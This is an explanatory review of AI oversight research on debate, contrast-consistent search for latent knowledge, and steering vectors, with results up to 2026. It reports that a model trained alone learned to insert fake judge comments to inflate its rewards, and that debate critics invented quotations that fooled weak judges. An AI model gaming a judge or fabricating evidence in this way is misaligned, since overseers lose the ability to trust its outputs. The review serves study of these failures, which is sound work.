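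The requirement about small changes is hard to meet. A long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential fails it, because slight doubts about each step add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. Honest provers therefore need robust arguments, which Barnes and Christiano thought were lacking for many important decisions. Prover-estimator debate makes it harder to win with an obfuscated falsehood, but it doesn't guarantee that every true claim has a robust argument.

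Guan and Hou also tried to train models this way on QuALITY questions and report that the models failed to learn truthful reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find, and say that scale alone does not explain the failure. But their models had only about a billion weights, and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so larger models might well behave differently.

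*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives another theoretical result, on how much the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. The judge then has to read only about log₂(s) + 3 bits, where s is the number of steps, or roughly 23 bits for a million steps. But the model assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't cover cases where Bob can't find the error.

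The UK AI Security Institute has examined how debate could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a system trained by debate to be honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, it requires debate to provide a trustworthy training signal, along with further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Convergence means that training settles on the strategies the theory describes, and exploration means that the system tries enough kinds of behaviour to find them. The sketch is useful mainly as a list of conditions to test. Nobody has yet shown that an advanced system meets all of them.

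### Results from 2026

Elasky and colleagues tested debate's training signal without hiding any information from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, compared with a consultant that chose its own answer, and had no measurable effect for the other two.

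Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) similarly found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic through self-play added little. If most of the benefit comes from a second opinion, these results provide little evidence about the long exchanges on which the 2018 theory relied.

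Debate was always meant for training, however, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model worked alone, and its reward was the share of eight judgements that accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a point for every point the solver lost.

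The solo model soon learned to exploit the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or an opponent, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy with debate was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the solo model and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because on real tasks without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

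Their critics were far from honest, however. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Telling critics to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded them for attacking. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The solver's answers improved even though the debates didn't always reward honesty, so the results only partly matched the 2018 proposal's predictions.

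A study with human judges gave a more hopeful result in October. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debates but changed little after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

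The people who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and 57.6 per cent is still not far above guessing. The 507 judgements were also spread over five experiments. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value of 1.0 for that comparison does not support the claim. With AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although that drop could be due to chance. These mixed results with AI judges matter a good deal because training with debate requires far more judgements than people can supply.

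### Has debate had a hype cycle?

Interest in debate grew. Sam Bowman, in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, called human-moderated debate between AIs his group's main agenda in this area. Anthropic (2023) described plans for a version with a trained judge and a single transcript in place of a tree of sub-questions. Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Arcadia Alignment have all worked on debate since. But the group of people working on it is fairly small, and several of the same names recur from 2018 to 2026. None of these projects shows the rush that the first part of the definition requires.

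Christiano, who had helped propose debate, also made an unusually frank public correction. But it came in 2020, before most of the experiments and before these groups took up the method, so researchers who joined later could read about the main problem before they started.

It is hardest to judge how far claims about debate exceeded the evidence. The hope that debate could verify arguments of any length went too far, but the researchers who proposed it had presented it as a hypothesis and withdrew it themselves. OpenAI's 2022 plan to use debate to help human evaluators relied on a method with an unsolved problem and little experimental support, though the company described this as research still to be done. Overall, debate looks more like a slow alternation of theory and experiment than a hype cycle. Eight years passed between the proposal and the DeepMind training results, which Kenton and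 colleagues believe are the first to show debate reducing reward hacking in a highly capable model. Those results cover only mathematics problems with known answers.

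## Contrast-consistent search and the search for hidden knowledge, 2022 to 2026

Debate tries to make a model's statements reliable enough for a judge to use. Another approach ignores the statements and looks inside the model for what it treats as true. In a December 2021 report, Paul Christiano and his research organisation ARC named the problem of getting at this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that nobody has a sure way to understand what a trained system believes, so if it knows something that people don't, they can't be certain of getting that information out.

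In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Collin Burns (2022) described a hypothetical future model that trains on dated news articles and becomes very good at predicting articles from future dates. The model would need to know a great deal about the world, but asking it questions might not reveal what it knows. If it has learned to continue human text, it may answer as a person would, mistakes included, and if it was trained with RLHF, it may give answers that raters can't fault. An ordinary linear probe doesn't solve this, because nobody can label training examples that are beyond human knowledge.

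### Training a probe without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels. Burns, then at Berkeley, later led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI. CCS relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a clear statement and its negation is true. The team expected few features inside a language model other than truth to obey this rule, so searching for a direction that did would have a good chance of finding truth.

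CCS starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to form a contrast pair. They run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each. CCS doesn't use labels marking which answer is right.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, then do the same for the "No" activations. They hope the remaining difference within each pair is mostly about truth.

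The probe then scores each activation, as in the example of harmful requests, and squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1. Call this number p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could meet this condition by giving 0.5 to everything, so the min term lowers the loss when at least one of the two numbers is close to zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives both 0.9, which is contradictory, the loss is 1.45. To answer a new question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and read anything above 0.5 as "Yes".

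The loss is also 0.01 if the probe gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.9, so CCS can't distinguish a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each probe both ways on the test data and keeping the better score. This uses a small amount of information from the test labels and means no probe can score below 50 per cent. They described a way to avoid using labels, by checking how the probe handles statements joined with "and", but did not use it in their evaluation. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used that kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make the method fully unsupervised.

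### The results and why they excited people

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering review sentiment, text topics, story endings, common sense and questions about a passage. As a baseline, they asked each model directly and adjusted its answers so that it chose each option half the time. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the baseline and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels.

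The average gain of four points was uneven across models. Accuracy rose from 58.8 to 71.5 per cent on T5 but fell by about two points on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain would have been just under two points. CCS had a clearer advantage in consistency, as its accuracy varied only about half as much across rewordings of the prompts.

In the most interesting test for alignment, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent when it was asked directly, while CCS stayed at about 83 per cent. CCS seemed to be finding the truth while the model said something false, but most of the models weren't misled, so their results couldn't test this idea. Burns and colleagues also noticed that models behaved much the same when the opening answers were correct, so UnifiedQA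 may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than imitating false answers.

Burns explained in his post that he cared about a method that needs no labels because, for such a method, questions that people can answer aren't necessarily fundamentally different from questions that they can't. Success on today's questions might therefore be real evidence about superhuman models. He loosely compared the result to "unsupervised mind reading" and wrote that it hadn't been clear to him before that a probe without labels could beat chance.

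OpenAI's alignment team was very excited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually scathing about alignment proposals, called it "Very Dignified Work!" A LessWrong moderator later wrote that they knew dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction. The timing helped because the ARC report was a year old and many people wanted progress on the problem it described. CCS also expressed truth as a short formula that anyone with some machine learning experience could try.

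Burns wrote that the paper did not show that CCS could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, recover superhuman knowledge, or catch a model that was actively deceiving people. But he hypothesised that a superhuman model would consistently represent only a few "truth-like" features, including its own beliefs. If so, researchers could list them all and would need little further information to identify the one that represented the model's beliefs. Much of the later criticism concerned this hypothesis.

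### Doubts during 2023

The first doubts appeared within the month. In December 2022, Robert Huben suggested that models might contain many truth-like features because they are good at playing roles (recounted in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*). For example, a model that can write as a flat-earther needs some record of what flat-earthers think is true.

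In March 2023, Fabien Roger built several probes that all had a low CCS loss and high accuracy. After training one, he trained another that had to be orthogonal to it, so that it couldn't reuse the same direction. He repeated this 20 times and accuracy barely fell. He also found that untrained probes with random weights scored about 75 per cent on some easy datasets, partly because each probe keeps the better of its two scores. Comparing CCS with random guessing, at 50 per cent, had therefore made it look better than it was.

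Roger also found that trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on new examples than a probe that always outputs 0.4. Such a constant probe has a loss of 0.2, since 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.16 + 0.04. The trained probes still tended to pick the right answer, but they often gave inconsistent probabilities to a statement and its negation.

Burns agreed with most of this and found the 20 directions interesting, but he disputed some of the conclusions. He pointed out that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors. The 20 probes might also sort statements into true and false in nearly the same way. If so, it wouldn't matter much which one a researcher used. This reply is reasonable for their datasets, where people knew the answers. It helps less with questions beyond human ability, where two probes that gave the same answers on everything people could check might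 start to give different ones.

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that CCS's performance came mostly from the contrast pairs and very little from the new loss. He drew his evidence from the original paper, in which Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that long predates neural networks and finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the difference between the two activations in each pair, PCA scored 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 for CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth was easy to find, while Emmons concluded that anyone who had the pairs could manage without the loss.

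PCA does not ignore consistency altogether, though. Let a and b be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. After the averages have gone, the variance that PCA maximises is:

variance of (a − b) = mean of a² + mean of b² − 2 × mean of ab

This is large when both positions are far from zero and have opposite signs, which is roughly what the CCS loss asks for. Emmons's comparison therefore shows that the specific CCS loss added little, but leaves open whether some form of consistency helped. Schouten and Bloem (2025) tied CCS more closely to PCA by rewriting it as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation PCA uses. Researchers can solve this version directly, and it performed about as well as the original.

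In mid-2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised a broader objection. They found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. For clear-cut questions, the property "most people believe this" is nearly always consistent too, because people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. A probe that tracked popular opinion could therefore have a low loss and still be wrong wherever most people are wrong.

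Other researchers looked for practical faults in CCS and ways to fix them. Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why it did poorly on autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, as chatbots do. Fry et al. (2023) tried a different loss function in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* and found tentative evidence that it did better than the original.

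*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) reported that CCS could fail when the mix of correct answers in the training data was unbalanced. Burns and colleagues had balanced every dataset, which requires knowing the answers. If the correct answer to every training question is "Yes", every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

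### The proof that truth is not singled out

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, published their critique of CCS in December 2023. They had hoped to use the method to detect deception, and Vikrant Varma said in the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that they were "initially pretty optimistic about this kind of approach".

Their main theoretical result takes only a few lines. Choose any property h that a question either has or lacks. For instance, let h be 1 if the question begins with the letter A and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives

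p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

"Are cats mammals?" begins with A, so h and p⁺ are 1 and p⁻ is 0. The squared difference is (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0, and the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻ is 0, so the loss is zero. For "Do cats fly?", h and p⁺ are 0 and p⁻ is 1. The squared difference is (0 − (1 − 1))² = 0, and the smaller value is again 0, so the loss is also zero. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which equals h, so it depends only on whether the question begins with A, even though the probe achieves the lowest possible CCS loss.

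Since h could be anything, the loss does not favor truth over any other property. Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar result for probes that are not perfectly confident. If the loss formula is slightly corrected to make it symmetrical, one can take any probe and reverse its answers to any number of questions without changing the loss.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple linear probe can represent them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged. Experiments are needed to show whether the problem arises in practice. Because such probes exist, any success of CCS has to depend on something besides the loss, such as which features stand out in the activations. Even if truth stands out on an easy dataset, it may not on questions that people can't check.

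### "Banana", "shed" and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and k-means clustering on three language models. Their featured results come mostly from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

They began with film reviews, where the probe should learn whether a review is positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS, PCA and k-means had all done well on the normal prompts, but their accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50 per cent on the altered ones. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, often perfectly.

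A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same number, so it would have a high loss. To get a low loss, a probe has to respond to a combination of the inserted word and the answer. The experiment therefore went further than the proof by showing that a real model's activations can contain such combinations in a form a linear probe can use.

Real data don't end in "Banana", so the team next added a character called Alice to the prompts. They described her as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion of each review, which they had chosen at random. The unsupervised methods mostly learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. With an instruction-tuned model, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear effect. They also cautioned that the probes may not have tracked anything like Alice's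 beliefs, because a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word she used matched the word at the end of the prompt.

In a subtler version of the experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to name the topic of a short text, and the worked examples showed Alice answering correctly unless the topic was a company. She answered those wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, yet on company texts almost half of them gave the answer Alice would have given. Those probes remained fairly accurate on other topics, so they hadn't failed altogether. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answer on company texts, so this result counts against CCS in particular.

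The most realistic test had no planted distraction. The researchers asked questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, using three prompts: a plain one, one about a careful professor who takes every question literally, and one with the same instructions but no professor. On Chinchilla, both alternatives gave better accuracy than the plain prompt, though differences on the other models were less systematic. A detector of what the model knows shouldn't depend on such wording. Without labels, a researcher also couldn't tell which prompt had worked best.

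Most of these tests were artificial, and they don't show how often CCS would fail on ordinary data. But a method meant for questions nobody can check needs to work when the data contain a distraction nobody has noticed. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that existing unsupervised methods were insufficient for discovering latent knowledge. They also rejected Burns's hypothesis that there would be only a few truth-like features. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and any of these sets of beliefs could pass a consistency check.

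This critique came almost exactly a year after the method, although Roger's results had come out after three months and Emmons's after five. By the end, the DeepMind researchers thought it more than 95 per cent likely that CCS would not directly help implement any alignment strategy. For unsupervised consistency methods in general, they put the likelihood at 70 per cent.

CCS seems to have had a small hype cycle. Dozens of people took an interest, and the public correction was unusually clear. Burns had listed most of the limits himself, so the gap between claims and tests is narrower than the excitement might suggest. However, the central premise, that few features besides truth would satisfy the consistency rule, went untested. Roger also thought readers had become too enthusiastic, and the paper's own PCA result should have made them more cautious about the loss. The correction was quick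 largely because CCS needed little compute and its code was public, so a few people could check it without access to a frontier model.

### What researchers kept

Farquhar and colleagues proposed their experiments as sanity checks for later methods. The idea was to plant a feature that isn't knowledge and see whether the probe picks it up. Random probes also became a baseline. Contrast pairs stayed in use longer than the loss they were designed for, and Farquhar and colleagues thought the pairs might still be useful for interpretability. Probes trained with labels did well in all their experiments, and later in the Gemma study. But these probes need labels that people can trust, so they don't solve the original problem of finding a model's hidden knowledge without such labels.

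One partial workaround is to train a probe on easy questions and hope that it still works on hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provided a way to test this, using models trained to answer untruthfully in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers, whether trained with or without labels, generalized from easy questions to harder ones and from truthful contexts to untruthful ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers and had built in the untruthfulness themselves.

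The idea of using consistency instead of labels returned in June 2025 with *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Burns was one of the researchers, as was Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together well enough for the model to predict each one from the others. A version for large datasets works as follows:

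- The model guesses a label for every example, and the program changes any labels that contradict one another.
- The program divides the examples into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and has it relabel the group that it left out.
- It does this for every group, removes any new contradictions, and repeats the whole process for several rounds.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues report in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that their method was competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, checking mathematics and judging how helpful an answer is. They also used it to train a chat assistant from the base version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which outperformed one trained similarly with human supervision. This is a much stronger result than CCS's four-point gain over asking the model directly. But the method relies on the model's own predictions, which Burns had deliberately avoided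 in 2022 because they largely reflect what humans would say. It also fails when the concept researchers want is not salient to the model, which is close to what went wrong with CCS.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence by how probable a model's behaviours are together, and treats coherence as a preference for labels that are simple to describe given what the model learned in its original training. Because that training acts as supervision, the process is semi-supervised even if nobody labels the new questions. The theory can explain why coherent labels are often accurate on familiar subjects. But a widespread misconception may also be simple to describe given the same training, so coherent labels aren't necessarily true.

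In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava, Roger and colleagues tested methods of this kind under conditions that are likely in real use. They compared CCS and PCA with probes trained on an easy task. They also tried a prompting method that repeatedly feeds a model its own labels. This method often produces labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization, with much less compute.

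Their tests used more natural distracting features than "Banana" and "Shed". When the prompt asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. They detected toxicity in online comments even when the prompt asked about sexual content. The result was similar for mathematics problems if the prompt included a user's opinion of the answer. Less prominent features, such as the tense of a sentence, did little harm to the results.

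Unbalanced training data had a more mixed effect. Most unsupervised methods did surprisingly well on mathematics even when nearly all the solutions in the training set were wrong. They did much worse at recognising malicious sequences of computer commands. Accuracy on that task was already low with balanced data, and it often fell further when nearly all the examples were safe. The result on malicious commands is more worrying because catching rare misbehaviour is one of the main uses people would want for such a method.

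Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method should assign low confidence to its labels for the opinions, but many assigned as much confidence to these as to their labels for the mathematics. The prompting method, which searched only for labels that fitted together well, found a set that did so very well but marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

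As possible remedies, Canavan and colleagues then tried combining several probes, in case at least one tracked truth, and using labelled easy questions to steer the search on hard ones. A combination of PCA directions avoided the political leaning in the political statements but failed on the online comments. No method did reliably well on all three challenges. The researchers didn't test methods that retrain the model itself, so their results don't show how the full 2025 algorithm would perform. They warn that a method could fail unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels to check it against.

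## Steering vectors, 2023 to 2026

Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's activations, for instance to make the model more honest or less likely to flatter, whereas contrast-consistent search only reads the activations.

### How to make a steering vector

The usual method starts with two sets of prompts that contrast in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same questions. Researchers run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

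v = (mean activation on the honest set) − (mean activation on the dishonest set)

When the model later works on a new prompt, they add a multiple of v at that layer, and the remaining layers carry on from the altered numbers:

new activation = old activation + α·v

Suppose each activation had only two entries, and the means were (3, 1) for the honest set and (1, 1) for the dishonest one. Then v is (2, 0). Its second entry is 0 because the two means have the same second entry. With a strength α of 0.5, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (2, 2), and with α at −0.5 it becomes (0, 2), which should make the model less honest.

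This procedure takes a few minutes and doesn't change the model's weights, so researchers can turn the effect up, down or off. But v contains every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the honest answers were also longer, adding v might make the model wordier too.

### The hopes of 2023

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that a single pair of prompts could be enough to steer a model. They subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference to its activations as it continued the sentence "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are so beautiful" instead of an insult. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, a small model by the standards of the time, mention weddings in over 90 per cent of its continuations, compared with about 2 per cent normally.

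Turner and colleagues hoped that vectors would steer models more reliably and effectively than prompts. They also thought vectors might bring out abilities that no prompt could. For example, a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might be able to write eloquent mathematics, but it would never do so because it had learned that such text is unlikely.

Their evidence on prompting was thin. A later version of the paper compares ways to make the OPT model less toxic. The vector lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while the prompting baseline raised it to 0.200 and so was easy to beat. The team left out fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) because they wanted to compare only lighter methods.

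In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider programme of reading and altering a model's internal representations. They listed honesty, power-seeking and jailbreaks among the problems it could help with. Their headline result was that they raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points, which they attributed to making the model more honest.

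In a related experiment, Zou and colleagues chose answers by reading the activations of three Llama 2 chat models, without steering them. Average accuracy rose from 32 to about 61 per cent. Asking the models to say in words how truthful each answer was raised it to 47 per cent, about half the gain. Zou and colleagues also warned that a fixed vector might control a model poorly because it pushes every input in the same direction. Computing a new vector for each input worked considerably better but required extra runs of the model.

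*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds, to average out the noise. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but each ended with a different answer letter. Adding the vector to Llama 2 13B raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer, which accepts correction by the developers, from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. A prompt asking for corrigible behaviour raised the probability to 0.79 alone and to 0.93 with the vector, so the two methods seemed to complement each other.

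Steering worked less well for sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy vector to the same model slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60. Each of these figures is an average over only 50 test questions. Large values of α also degraded the model's writing.

### Why averages were misleading

A steering vector can have a positive average effect even if it pushes the model away from the desired answer on many inputs. If it moves a model three points towards the desired answer on half the questions and one point away on the other half, the average is a gain of one point. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined each question separately, on 40 datasets and two chat models.

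For each question, the researchers measured how much the model preferred the target answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results. A rising line means the vector works on that question, and a falling line means it has the opposite of the intended effect. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets the line fell for almost half the questions.

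The answer letters were part of the explanation. The researchers had balanced the training data so that "A" and "B" were the target answer equally often, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter changed from one dataset to the next. This bias accounted for much of the variation on some datasets and little on others. Some of the unreliability may therefore come from the multiple-choice format, and Tan and colleagues' results don't show how often steering goes wrong in ordinary prose.

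Vectors that had worked on the original prompts mostly still worked when the prompts around the questions changed, though on average less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback, because people most want steering where a model doesn't already behave as they would like.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links reliability to how well the examples agree. The vector (2, 0) could come from two pairs that each differ by (2, 0), or from one pair that differs by (4, 3) and another that differs by (0, −3). In the second case, neither difference points in the direction of the average. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way as their average, and when the two groups of activations were clearly separate. Researchers can check both conditions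 before using a vector.

### AxBench and the strength of prompting

None of this work compared many steering methods with good prompts on a large scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did so on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts and tried to make the model work each concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

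score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets a zero.

The steering vectors were differences between means, as described above, computed from 144 labelled examples per concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer towards it. For sparse autoencoders, the vector was the direction of one latent. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in a text, measured by AUROC as in the harmful-requests example.

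| Method | Detecting a concept (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won easily. The table also shows that a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept but nearly useless for steering towards it. The linear probe came close to the top on the detection test and did worst of these methods on the steering test.

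The gap between prompting and the simple vectors was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means stayed at 0.24. Larger models follow instructions better, and prompting seems likely to keep improving as developers train models to do what users ask.

Alex Turner, the first author of the activation addition work, went on to study steering in Gemini at Google DeepMind. His team used BiDPO, which learns a vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of subtracting mean activations. The vectors improved truthfulness in earlier Gemini models, but with newer versions the prompting baselines had become much stronger and BiDPO no longer beat them. In early 2025 the team reported this as its reason for ending the project, which few groups do.

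I think steering vectors had a hype cycle, at least as a general way to control models. Interest rose quickly in 2023, and hopes that steering would beat prompting went well beyond the test results. Tan and colleagues wrote that earlier work may have been over-optimistic because it ignored the variation between inputs. Wu and colleagues called their own results "sobering evidence" of the limits of steering, but also pointed to ReFT-r1 as a sign that it could still improve.

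### The 2026 reply

Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the low score for sparse autoencoders to poor descriptions of the latents. They took their concepts from automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website, and acknowledged that these often captured single words rather than broader ideas. If a latent's label is wrong, steering with it will produce the wrong concept, however well the latent works.

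Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this excuse. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". If a latent was active mainly in posts with a certain tag, they used that tag as its label. They discarded rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They held back four of the forums and one of the two layers while they tuned the method, which makes it less likely that they merely fitted it to the test.

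With an alcohol latent boosted this way, the larger Gemma model correctly told a user how to say "good evening" in French, then advised drinking responsibly. That answer scored 1.5 out of 2. With a China latent boosted, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing, and scored zero.

On several forums, the average score came close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen also repeated the original procedure with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, and got results largely in line with AxBench. These results are good evidence that AxBench understated what some latents can do.

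The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers, and did not run LoRA on their own tags. Prompting scored higher on those tags than on AxBench, perhaps because the tags were simpler, so LoRA might well have scored higher too. They did find that the gap between sparse autoencoders and prompting mostly closed on the concept score alone, which suggests that the labels were really better and not just easier for the judge to recognise.

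Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each latent, and they describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues wrote in the AxBench paper that they also chose a strength for each concept, so the two studies may not differ much on this point.

A more basic difference is how the concepts are chosen. In AxBench, somebody names a concept and each method has to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched many latents and tags and kept the best-matching pairs, so a user who wants a particular concept may not find it among the 50. The search also needs labelled posts, and anyone who has those could subtract two means instead. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun that baseline on their tags either.

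Choosing latents well does seem to matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and compared how easy their latents were to describe with how well they steered. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means roughly that in any pair of sparse autoencoders, the one with more describable latents also steered better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they picked the latents that most changed the model's confidence about its next token, steering scores rose by 52.5 per cent over an earlier selection method, and the correlation with describability disappeared.

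Jørgensen and Hansen's reply therefore answers the claim that sparse autoencoders are hopeless at steering, but it does not overturn AxBench's main conclusion. They acknowledge that prompting still worked better, and they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

### A use in auditing

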